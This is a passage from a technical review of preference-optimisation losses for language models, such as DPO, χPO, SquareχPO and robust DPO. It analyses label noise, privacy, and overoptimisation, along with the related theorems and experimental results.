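A finite target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO shifts the log-odds between two responses by a fixed 1/(2β). If π_ref favours the rejected response by more than that, the trained policy still favours it when IPO's loss is zero. At β = 0.1, this happens when π_ref makes the rejected response more than e^5 (about 148) times as likely as the preferred one. Log-loss would eventually reverse such a pair if its label never varied, but only because β does not limit the shift in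 that case.

### Curvature, normalisation and the data

A flat loss also makes it harder to translate low training loss into a good policy. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse a general family of offline methods on this basis. Their target π* is the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair separately, and they assume that the policy class contains it. If a trained policy π has an expected loss within ε of the minimum, they prove that

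average D_KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½ · e^R · Cε/c.

Here c is the curvature of the loss around the optimum, and R limits the size of the log-ratio gaps. C measures how much larger the error in the policy's centred log-probabilities can be on π*'s responses than on those in the data.

Squared error on the margin has the same curvature everywhere. Log-loss has curvature p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.0066 at a margin of 5. For the same value of ε/c, log-loss therefore has to be about 38 times closer to its minimum at a margin of 5 than at 0. Agarwal and colleagues favour squared error for this reason. They do not analyse the Brier loss, whose average is even flatter, with a curvature at the optimum of 2p²(1 − p)², or about 0.00009 at a margin of 5. The argument for the Brier loss has to rest on label noise, where SquareχPO's guarantees improve on χPO's.

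Each loss has its own target policy π*, and the theorem compares how closely each method approaches its own target, not how good the targets are. For log-loss, π* is the KL-regularised optimum for the true reward if preferences follow Bradley-Terry. For squared error, π* is that optimum if the preference probability is ½ plus half the reward difference, a linear model that Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic.

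Normalisation also affects the target. DPO and IPO divide the policy's probability by π_ref, while SLiC-HF and several others use the policy's probability alone. With log-loss, β = 1 and Bradley-Terry preferences, the target is proportional to π_ref · exp(r*) if the loss normalises by π_ref, and to exp(r*) if it does not. In the second case, the network has to represent a policy that does not depend on how likely each response is under the reference model. The theorem holds in both cases if the policy class contains the target, but that assumption is less plausible without π_ref.

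The bound depends explicitly only on how well the data cover π*, whereas the guarantees for DPO depend on coverage of all policies. But the proof also assumes that no policy in the class gives any response a log-probability below −R/4. If some 100-token response has a probability of ½ per token, R is at least 277 and e^R is at least about 10^120. A bound that large can hold even when the data cover the other policies very poorly. The theorem helps identify what matters, but it is not useful for estimating how much data a language model needs.

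Agarwal and colleagues tested some of these predictions on a summarisation benchmark. IPO's squared error outperformed DPO's log-loss, and dropping π_ref reduced quality slightly but consistently.

### Comparisons in trained models

*Generalized Preference Optimization* also used summarisation but found that none of the six losses was clearly best. In a synthetic test, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the dataset, and the researchers trained much smaller models on those labels with each loss. They varied β and the learning rate, saved the models every 2,000 steps and measured win rates on 256 prompts. For all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, with similar peaks at similar divergences.

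The best β was near 1 for squared error and the squared hinge, and near 10 for most of the other losses. The quadratic expansion around a margin of zero predicts a smaller difference in the same direction, since log-loss needs twice the β of the paper's squared error, whose target is 1, for the same regularisation. This does not explain a factor of ten, but the losses also differ away from zero, and the win rates are noisy.

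A second test used the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally well. The best results came with β between 0.1 and 1, and choosing β well mattered more than choosing the loss. The Savage loss is the Brier loss, so these experiments compared Brier loss with log-loss under DPO's link and showed no meaningful difference.

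The broadest comparison is by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained eight methods from the same fine-tuned models and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. For summarisation, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge 500 outputs. For general instructions, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the UltraChat dataset, then trained them on UltraFeedback comparisons. The table gives win rates for the summaries and for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, an instruction-following benchmark.

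| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | ArenaHard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | – | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

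DPO and IPO differ only in the outer loss, and their scores are within 0.2 percentage points of each other on both tasks. This gap is far smaller than the uncertainty, which is about 2 points either way on ArenaHard. None of the eight methods uses the Brier loss.

It mattered more whether the loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores (pairwise) or scores each response separately (pointwise). On ArenaHard with the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. With four methods of each type, a random ranking would produce this result one time in 70. Mistral 7B showed the same separation. With the 3B model, the differences were small and inconsistent on both tasks.

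Gorbatovski and colleagues offer an explanation based on the fact that adding the same constant to both scores changes a pointwise loss but not DPO's margin. Training with a pointwise loss therefore uses some of the network's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down without changing their order. They argue that this matters at intermediate difficulty, when the network has enough capacity to make such shifts but not enough to also learn the harder comparisons. The same invariance lets DPO move probability to unseen responses, so it may help at the best β but do harm when training goes too far.

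The training procedure had larger effects than the choice between DPO's and IPO's losses. The original ORPO combines fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage. Separating them raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Adding a tunable β to ASFT raised its summarisation win rate by 43.4 points. With the 8B model, SimPO and ORPO had the two highest ArenaHard scores, although neither uses π_ref in its loss. This does not fit the decline found in the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, but both methods also average log-probabilities over the length of the response, which that analysis does not cover.

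## Training on mislabelled or privatised preferences

On ordinary preference data, the choice between log-loss and squared error makes little difference. SquareχPO is designed for datasets with many wrong labels, whether from mistakes, tampering, or randomisation that the developer added to protect annotators' privacy.

### Corrupted labels and randomised response

Zhou and colleagues use a standard model of corruption named after the statistician Peter Huber. Each label follows the annotators' true preference probabilities with probability 1 − α, and otherwise comes from another source, which may favour either response and may differ from pair to pair. The learner doesn't know which labels are corrupted or which response the other source favours.

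Suppose two responses have a reward gap of 1, so the better one should win 73% of the time. If α = 0.1 and every bad label favours the worse response, the better one wins only 66% of the recorded comparisons. But a true rate of 62%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.49, would also produce 66% if every bad label favoured the better response, so no number of labels can distinguish the two cases.

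Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, can protect annotators' privacy. Software flips each label with a known probability, 1/(1 + e^ε), before it reaches the developer. Here ε is a privacy parameter, not an estimation error as in earlier sections. Seeing the recorded label can change someone's odds about the annotator's real answer by a factor of at most e^ε. This guarantee is called local differential privacy, and it is stronger when ε is smaller.

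At ε = 1, about 27% of labels flip. A response that truly wins 73% of the time then wins 61% of the recorded comparisons, and a developer who ignored the flipping would estimate a reward gap of 0.43 instead of 1. Because the flip rate is known, the developer can correct for it with the factor

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The estimation error grows in proportion to c(ε), so matching the accuracy of clean labels takes about c(ε)² times as much data.

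| ε | Labels flipped | c(ε) | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1.10 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 27% | 2.16 | 4.7 times |
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.08 | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 48% | 20.0 | 401 times |

### The SquareχPO objective

Let z be +1 if the recorded label favours the first response listed and −1 if it favours the second. Let m be the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, computed with χPO's link and clipped at ±2R_max. SquareχPO chooses the policy that minimises

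Σ [2σ(m) − 1 − c(ε) · z]².

Without randomised response, c(ε) = 1 and each term is four times the Brier loss. The model's predicted average label is 2σ(m) − 1. In the example with a reward gap of 1, the true average is 0.46. Flipping labels at ε = 1 reduces it to 0.21, and multiplying by c(1) ≈ 2.16 restores it.

The squared loss makes this correction exact. If h = 2σ(m) − 1, then each term expands to

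h² − 2h · c(ε)z + c(ε)²,

because z² = 1. The label appears only in the middle term, whose average is the same as with clean labels. The expected loss is therefore the clean loss plus c(ε)² − 1, whatever the policy, and the same policy minimises both. The cost is variance. At ε = 1 the targets are ±2.16, although no prediction can go beyond ±1. For two equally good responses, the variance of the target rises from 1 to 4.7, which is where the extra data requirement comes from.

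Zhou and colleagues also rely on the squared loss being bounded. Reversing one label changes the uncorrected loss by at most 4, and the corrected loss at ε = 1 by at most 8.7, whatever probability the model assigns to the label. Log-loss generally has no such limit, but χPO's clip keeps the change to at most 2R_max. The advantage of the squared loss is therefore clearest when rewards cover a wide range or an implementation omits the clip.

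### Corruption before and after privatisation

Corruption can happen before randomised response, for example when an annotator misreads a question, or afterwards, when someone tampers with the stored labels. SquareχPO uses the same objective in both cases and does not need to know α. Under the assumptions of χPO's own theorem, its shortfall against a comparator π* is at most of order

κ · (c(ε) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + residual), where κ = e^(2R_max) · (V_max/R_max) · √C.

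C is again the comparator's coverage coefficient, so this is a single-policy guarantee. The residual depends on the order of events and the analysis used.

| Order | Residual in the original analysis | Residual in the later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, then randomised response | √α | α |
| Randomised response, then corruption | √(c(ε) · α) | c(ε) · α |

Adding data reduces the first term of the bound but not the residual. Zhou and colleagues proved the √α version of the bound in 2025 and said they believed it could be improved. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* then proved smaller residuals for the same algorithm. At α = 0.01, the residual falls from 0.1 to 0.01 when corruption comes first.

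In the original proof, corruption adds a term to the squared prediction error. This term is the average over pairs of the model's error multiplied by the shift in the pair's average label, which is at most 2α. Replacing the model's error with its largest possible value gives a squared error of order α, so the error is of order √α. If we instead keep the model's actual error in the product, the squared error is at most of order α times the error, so the error is at most of order α. The later paper shows that no method can improve the dependence on α and c(ε), although the factor κ may be improvable.

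That factor can be large. With R_max = 3, V_max = 6 and C = 4, κ is about 1,600. The bound is then uninformative unless fewer than about 0.2% of labels are corrupt, even with unlimited data and constants ignored.

The order of corruption and randomised response matters because the correction multiplies every recorded label by c(ε). If a label is corrupted first, randomised response then flips it at the known rate, and the multiplication only compensates for that flipping. If a label is corrupted afterwards, no random flipping follows to weaken its effect, so the correction makes it count c(ε) times as much.

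For the earlier pair with a reward gap of 1, with ε = 1, α = 0.1 and every bad label favouring the worse response, the estimated gap is 0.65 if corruption happens before privatisation and 0.40 if it happens after. At ε = 0.1, corruption after privatisation would make the worse response appear to win every time. Strong privacy therefore leaves a dataset much more vulnerable to someone who can edit the stored labels, or to annotators who bypass the randomiser.

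Zhou and colleagues extend the method to preferences that no reward function can represent. They change only how the preference model is fitted, because the later rounds of self-play use unlabelled pairs.

### Protecting prompts and responses

Randomised response protects only the label, but a prompt can reveal more about a person than their choice between two answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore give a second version of SquareχPO, in which a trusted developer holds the raw data and protects whole rows. Replacing any one row (its prompt, responses and label) must change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

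Instead of minimising the total squared loss L(π), this version draws a policy at random with probability proportional to

exp(−ε · L(π)/8).

If two policies' total losses differ by 40 and ε = 1, the one with the lower loss is about 148 times as likely to be drawn. Replacing a row changes L by at most 4, which changes each policy's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights also changes by at most this factor, so each policy's probability of being drawn changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

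The bound is tighter than under randomised response because 1 + 1/√ε replaces c(ε). At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 4 instead of 20. However, annotators have to trust the developer with their real answers. The residual error from corruption is still √α in this version, because the later analysis covers only privatised labels.

Drawing the policy is impractical for a language model because the exact procedure requires computing the loss for every policy in the class, which means every setting of the network's weights. An approximate sampler would need its own proof of privacy. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the result as a theoretical benchmark for a future efficient algorithm.

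### A proof-of-concept experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the label-privacy version on a small synthetic dataset. They used GPT-4o to write 1,697 financial questions, each with a low-risk answer marked as preferred and a high-risk answer marked as rejected. In one example, the question is how to use $12,500 saved for green construction funds, and the preferred answer is to choose diversified holdings over speculative start-ups. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on the preferred answers, then trained it with χPO and SquareχPO on 85% of the pairs, using ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Llama 3 70B compared the resulting models' answers with the fine-tuned model's on the test prompts (10% of the dataset).

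| Order | χPO win rate | SquareχPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, then randomised response | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Randomised response, then corruption | 59.8% | 60.0% |

These figures are averages over five random seeds. The published standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05 must be fractions, not percentage points, because a single test prompt accounts for about 0.6 points. SquareχPO's 2.8-point lead is therefore about one standard error, and its 0.2-point lead is negligible.

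The gap between the two orders is larger. It arises because corruption in the experiment always makes a label wrong, but randomised response applied afterwards can flip it back to the right answer. About 40% of labels end up wrong when corruption comes first, and 44% when randomised response comes first.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the squared loss, because SquareχPO includes the privacy correction, whereas χPO apparently ran with its ordinary, uncorrected log-loss. A fairer test would have applied the correction to both methods.

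### Correcting the log-loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct DPO's log-loss for a known flip rate q. Write ℓ(m) for the log-loss when m is the margin of the response recorded as preferred. Their method, robust DPO, uses

[(1 − q) · ℓ(m) − q · ℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2q).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, it simplifies to

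ℓ(m) − q/(1 − 2q) · m.

Robust DPO therefore adds a constant term to DPO's gradient that widens the margin in the recorded direction. This term is 0.58 at a flip rate of 27% and 2 at 40%. It widens the margin in the wrong direction on mislabelled pairs, but these are a minority, so its average effect is in the right direction.

Conservative DPO, a popular heuristic, replaces the minus sign with a plus and omits the division. This treats each recorded label as true with probability 1 − q, which discourages large margins. With plenty of data, it moves the estimate further from the truth than ordinary DPO does. For the pair with a reward gap of 1 and a 27% flip rate, ordinary DPO estimates a gap of 0.43 and conservative DPO estimates 0.20. Conservative DPO does not correct for the flipped labels, but it can still help as a regulariser when data are scarce.

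A third option is to keep maximum likelihood and predict the recorded label. If the model assigns the labelled preference probability p, the recorded label has probability (1 − q)p + q(1 − p), and the loss is its negative logarithm. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this because the loss's average differs from the clean DPO loss. But its minimiser is still correct with enough data, because the recorded probabilities determine the true ones. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* combines this loss with χPO's link in a method called PrivχPO. It proves a bound with the same dependence on c(ε) as SquareχPO's, so privacy alone is no reason to abandon the log-loss.

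The table shows how strongly each loss widens the margin of the recorded preference when 27% of labels flip. SquareχPO's objective is divided by four so that it matches the Brier loss when no labels flip.

| p for the recorded label | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | PrivχPO | SquareχPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.57 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
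| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In PrivχPO and SquareχPO, a label has almost no effect on the gradient when the model gives it very low probability, while in robust DPO such a label has a larger effect than in DPO. Robust DPO also keeps increasing the margin when the model already gives the label high probability. On a pair with only one label, its loss falls without limit as the margin grows, which worsens DPO's problem with pairs whose labels always agree. The theory for robust DPO avoids this by bounding the size of the policy's parameters.

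Chowdhury and colleagues bound the shortfall under that limit by a multiple of √(d/n)/(1 − 2q) when the policies' log-probabilities are linear in d known features and the data cover every direction of the feature space. Robust DPO therefore needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels. This factor equals c(ε)² under randomised response, and is 25 at a flip rate of 40%. Their bound for neural networks includes an error that more data do not remove. SquareχPO's bound has no such term for random flips, and it depends only on the comparator's coverage, not every policy's.

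Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on the same kind of film-review task as Rafailov and colleagues, where the true reward is positive sentiment. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, the mean rewards were as follows.

| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
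| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The same correction raised the mean reward of two-stage RLHF from 0.78 to 0.94. But the task suits a method that optimises aggressively, because positive sentiment is the only goal and a policy can hardly be too positive. With rewards near 1, the results also can't show whether larger margins do any harm.

A second test used comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, with an assumed flip rate of 10%. For Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51% over the fine-tuned model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The ranking was the same for GPT-2-large.

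None of these corrections handles arbitrary corruption, because the developer has no flip rate to put into the formula. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* leaves open whether log-loss has a guarantee under such corruption. The paper attributes the difficulty to log-loss being unbounded, though the clip in χPO may avoid this problem.

### Guarding against doubtful labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do not assume a flip rate. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate η of how often annotators would prefer y to y′. It then minimises DPO's log-loss for the worst probability η′ that satisfies

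(η′ − η)²/(η(1 − η)) ≤ s,

where s is a limit chosen by the developer. (The paper calls it ρ, which here stands for the density ratio.)

The left-hand side is a chi-squared divergence that compares two probabilities for the same label, so it measures doubt about what annotators prefer, whereas χPO's divergence compares the trained policy with π_ref. DPO-PRO keeps DPO's logarithmic link, so a rare response with a mistakenly high reward can still come to dominate its policy.

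The worst probability has a simple formula: move η by √(s · η(1 − η)) towards the response that the model currently disfavours, stopping at 0 or 1. Because reversing a label changes the log-loss by exactly the margin, the result is DPO's loss plus a penalty of

√(s · η(1 − η)) · |m|,

apart from that stopping rule. The penalty is largest when annotators are evenly divided. With s = 0.1, a pair with η = 0.73 has a best margin of 0.37 instead of 1, and any pair with η between 0.35 and 0.65 has a best margin of zero. DPO-PRO then aims to leave the odds between those two responses as they were under π_ref.

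If η is 0 or 1, DPO-PRO's penalty disappears and the method becomes ordinary DPO. A dataset with one vote per pair therefore gets no protection unless the developer smooths the labels first, for example by replacing 1 with 0.95. DPO-PRO is better suited to data with several votes per pair, or with probabilities from a reward model or a language-model judge.

Kim, Verma and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). A reward model supplied the label probabilities, and the researchers mixed each one with the probability of the opposite label to simulate label switching. They compared DPO-PRO with DPO and with Dr. DPO, which guards against changes in the whole distribution of prompts, responses and labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that under Dr. DPO a flipped label's influence does not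 vanish, even as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Reward model: no switching | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o-mini: no switching | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
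| DPO-PRO, s = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, s = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, s = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

At 30% switching, the paper's figures show that DPO and Dr. DPO both had higher win rates and average rewards than DPO-PRO under the reward model, although the text states that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, DPO-PRO led only at 60% switching.

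When 60% of the labels are switched, they favour the wrong response more often than the right one, and a true preference of 90% becomes 42%. Fitting such labels makes a model worse, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage. DPO-PRO's lead at 60% is therefore weak evidence that it can extract the right preferences from noisy data.

A second experiment used a phone service run by ARMMAN, an organisation that sends health advice to mothers in India. A language model wrote reward functions for scheduling live calls, following instructions such as favouring young and low-income mothers. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of candidate functions ten times, and the share of votes was used as η. Llama 3 8B was trained on 9,500 such pairs. Without switching, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons with the functions in the training data and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. At 30% switching, DPO fell to 45.0%, while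 DPO-PRO rose to 63.9% and Dr. DPO rose from 40.0% to 54.8%. These win rates may be too noisy to rank the methods, because damaging the labels should not improve a method this much and the paper gives no error margins.

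## Results in language-model training, and other remedies for overoptimisation

The financial-advice experiment compared χPO with SquareχPO on damaged labels, so it gives little evidence about whether χPO improves on DPO with ordinary labels. Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO themselves, using ordinary labels for summarising Reddit posts.

### The χPO experiment

Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of Pythia 1B and used the same learning rate, batch size and set of about 92,900 comparisons. Training lasted one, two or four epochs (passes through the data), with β at 0.05 or 0.005. Each model summarised 512 held-out posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with the dataset's own. The table gives the win rates at the end of training, averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors.

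| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% ± 0.8 | 56.1% ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% ± 0.7 | 48.0% ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% ± 3.9 | 50.6% ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% ± 1.5 | 52.8% ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% ± 0.2 | 51.6% ± 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues regard β = 0.05 and one epoch as a standard setup for DPO. In this setup, χPO scores 0.7 points higher than DPO, but the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the difference is too small to show which method is better. Both methods also achieved their best scores in the table with this setup.

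With longer training, the gap grows to 5.8 points and then 10, both several standard errors. Huang and colleagues also measured win rates every 250 steps during two epochs of training. DPO peaked about halfway through the first epoch and then declined, while χPO improved smoothly and levelled off in the second.

χPO did not escape the decline altogether. Its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8 points between two epochs and four. The cause is unclear, because the two-epoch run used the link ρ + log ρ and the four-epoch run used the softer ρ^¼ + 0.1 · log ρ.

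The collapse of DPO at β = 0.005 is easier to explain. For a margin of 1, the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected summaries must differ by 200. Suppose π_ref gives each token of a 50-token summary probability ½. The preferred summary's log-ratio can then rise to at most 35, when its probability reaches 1, so the rejected summary's log-ratio must fall to −165 or lower. That makes each token of the rejected summary about 27 times less likely on average, and training a network to do this will probably make many of its other predictions worse.

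With the softer link that χPO used at β = 0.005, the margin reaches 1 when the preferred response's log-ratio is about 21 and the rejected response's is unchanged. DPO at β = 0.05 requires a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios for the same margin. χPO at the smaller β therefore requires about as much change as DPO at the larger one, so the rows with the most striking differences, at the bottom of the table, mostly compare a reasonable setting for χPO with an unreasonable one for DPO.

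The link still matters at larger margins. To raise the margin from 1 to 2, DPO at β = 0.05 has to widen the gap by another 20, while the softer link at β = 0.005 needs only another 3. This may be why χPO at β = 0.005 still won 51.6% of comparisons after four epochs, when DPO at β = 0.05 had fallen to 38.0%.

Huang and colleagues report results for χPO at two values of β that differ by a factor of ten, though they describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude. They also retuned the link at each value. If they chose among the four candidate links by the win rates they report, that choice alone could have added a point or two to χPO's scores, but it could not account for the larger gaps.

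### A fairer comparison

At the same β, χPO's policy stayed much closer to π_ref in KL divergence than DPO's, on average over two of the three seeds. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that χPO better balances bias and overfitting. But the full link ρ + log ρ regularises more strongly at equal β, so we would expect a smaller divergence even if the link had no other benefit. Increasing β would also keep DPO closer to π_ref.

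DPO might do better with a larger β than either value used in the experiment, since larger values worked best in the summarisation tests of *Generalized Preference Optimization*. A fair test would try several values of β for each method and plot win rate against KL divergence. If χPO's curve peaked higher, its policies would be achieving a higher win rate at the same distance from π_ref. χPO would only be moving the policy away from π_ref more slowly if the curves coincided.

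*AlphaPO* (2025) changes the shape of SimPO's reward function. The two methods reached similar KL divergences from the starting model, but AlphaPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7% to 10% higher in relative terms. Its advantage therefore did not come simply from moving a different distance from the starting model.

Even if two methods perform equally well at the same KL from the reference model, the one that moves away from that model more slowly during training can be more useful in practice. A developer who can do only a few training runs may prefer a method that still works when β is too small or training goes on too long. The summarisation results support χPO most clearly on its tolerance of these errors.

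The experiment differs from the theory in two ways. χPO's guarantee concerns the average reward of sampled responses, but Huang and colleagues generated summaries greedily, taking the most likely token at each step. χPO leaves more probability on less likely responses, and greedy decoding does not show how good those responses are. The guarantee also requires the compared summaries to be samples from π_ref, but they cannot be, because they came from a dataset published in 2020, three years before Pythia. χPO's good results under these conditions are encouraging, but they do not test the theorem.

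### χPO on larger models

Independent tests of χPO appear to be rare. Gorbatovski and colleagues left it out of their comparison of eight methods. *LSC-DPO* (2026) tests a new variant on two 8-billion-parameter models and compares it with ten others, but not with χPO.

One exception is *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, which uses χPO as a baseline for its method, PEPO. The researchers trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured how often their answers on AlpacaEval 2 beat those of the starting model. The table gives each method's win rate at its best epoch.

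| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 87.2% ± 1.2 |
| χPO | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 82.8% ± 1.3 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 69.7% ± 1.6 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

χPO clearly improved both models, so the method is not confined to one-billion-parameter summarisers. It lost to PEPO by about 5 points on each. Against DPO with a supervised term, which also aims to prevent overoptimisation, it won by 10 points on Mistral and drew on Llama.

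The table leaves out ordinary DPO, whose results the paper shows as separate training curves. DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped sharply on every model. Comparing methods at their best epochs shows their peak win rates but hides any later decline, and resisting that decline is the main advantage claimed for χPO.

UltraFeedback's responses came from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, so π_ref did not generate the data here either. PEPO's researchers attribute χPO's deficit to this mismatch, and they support the explanation with the small problem described earlier, in which χPO fails. In that problem, the best response made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.00025 under π_ref. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.001, χPO's exact optimum would give that response a probability of about 12% even if every reward estimate were correct, while the KL optimum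 would give it nearly 100%.

A mismatch this extreme exaggerates the problem, since UltraFeedback's responses differ from those of a Llama or Mistral model in less obvious ways. The experiment also did not include a version with responses sampled from π_ref, so it cannot show how much of the 5-point gap the mismatch explains.

### Other remedies

Changing the link is one of several ways to limit overoptimisation. They differ in what they require during training.

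| Remedy | Change to DPO | New responses | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | Rewards the policy for keeping the data's responses likely | No | No |
| Importance weights | Reweights pairs by how likely the current policy is to produce them | No | No |
| Ensemble | Trains several policies and keeps what they agree on | No | No |
| KL penalty on fresh samples | Penalises drift in what the policy actually generates | Yes | No |
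| On-policy comparisons | Trains on labelled pairs from the current policy | Yes | Yes |
| Early stopping | Ends training at a chosen checkpoint | For evaluation | For evaluation |

### Adding a supervised term

Several groups proposed this remedy in 2024. Their objective is

maximise a · β · E_{y∼π_ref}[log π(y | x)] − L(π),

where L is the DPO loss and a sets the strength of the new term. In practice, developers can compute that term on the preferred responses, whose log-probabilities DPO already needs, so it costs almost nothing beyond another parameter to tune.

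The term counters one weakness of DPO's loss. Among policies with the same margin on a pair, it favours those that keep the preferred response likely.

In the theoretical argument, the term is a form of pessimism. An imagined opponent chooses a reward function that makes the policy look bad, but is penalised for rewards that fit the labels poorly. A policy that scores well against this opponent cannot rely on rewards that the data leave uncertain. Finding such a policy directly is hard for a language model, so the method reverses the order. The opponent first chooses a reward r, and the policy is then the KL-regularised optimum π_r.

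After this reversal, the opponent's problem simplifies. The regularised advantage of π_r over π_ref is

E_{π_r}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] − β · D_KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) = β · D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_r),

which follows from writing r as β log ρ plus a constant. Making the advantage small therefore means keeping π_ref's responses likely under π_r, and this is what the supervised term does.

The reversal is safe if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. Huang and colleagues' four-response problem, where the class contains only two reward functions, shows what can go wrong otherwise. When neither rare response appears in the data, the supervised term cannot break the tie between the two functions, because π_ref makes both rare responses equally likely. The method may therefore choose the wrong function, in which case it gives the bad response 60% of the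 time at β = 0.1 and n = 100, as DPO does.

Averaging the two functions would solve the problem, but the average is not in the class. With the average, both rare responses would have an estimated reward of ½, and the KL-regularised policy would choose the safe response 97% of the time, losing only 0.003 in true reward. This policy also does better on the supervised term than the other two.

Neural networks do not form a convex class, because there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the average of two others. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee for the method, but it does not show that the method fails in practice, because a large network can approximate far more than two reward functions. The Llama result above, where χPO and the supervised term finished a point apart, suggests that the lack of convexity need not matter much. The Mistral result suggests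 that it sometimes might, though that result has many other possible explanations.

### Importance weights

The reweighting that Nguyen and colleagues propose multiplies the loss on each pair by

w = ρ(y⁺) · ρ(y⁻),

which makes averages over π_ref's pairs match averages over the current policy's. When both policies can produce the same responses, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh pairs, and the squared term's gradient again points in the direction of the KL gradient. In their problem with four actions, the two gradients stayed closely aligned at every β from 0.05 to 1.

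Computing the weights doesn't require generating new responses, because a DPO trainer already computes the log-ratios. The weights should multiply the gradient without being differentiated themselves. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the responses in the data less likely, which would drive the weights to zero.

The difficulty is variance. If both responses in a pair have 100 tokens and training has made each token about 11% more likely, the weight is e^20, or nearly 500 million. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights to prevent such pairs from taking over, which makes the estimate biased. (Their formula prints a maximum where a cap needs a minimum.)

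Coverage also limits the method. A weighted average over n old pairs is only about as precise as an average over n/C² fresh pairs, where C is the current policy's coverage coefficient. For example, 100,000 old pairs are equivalent to about 13,000 fresh pairs at C = 2.78, and to less than one at C = 1,000.

The weights cannot supply information about responses missing from the dataset, and they may make it harder for a model that has drifted from the data to return. When a pair's log-ratios have fallen to −8 and −13, its weight is about 8 × 10^(−10), so the pair has almost no influence on training. The method should work best if it stops the drift early. Nguyen and colleagues report that it reduced overoptimisation, especially when regularisation was weak, and outperformed other regularised methods.

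### Ensembles

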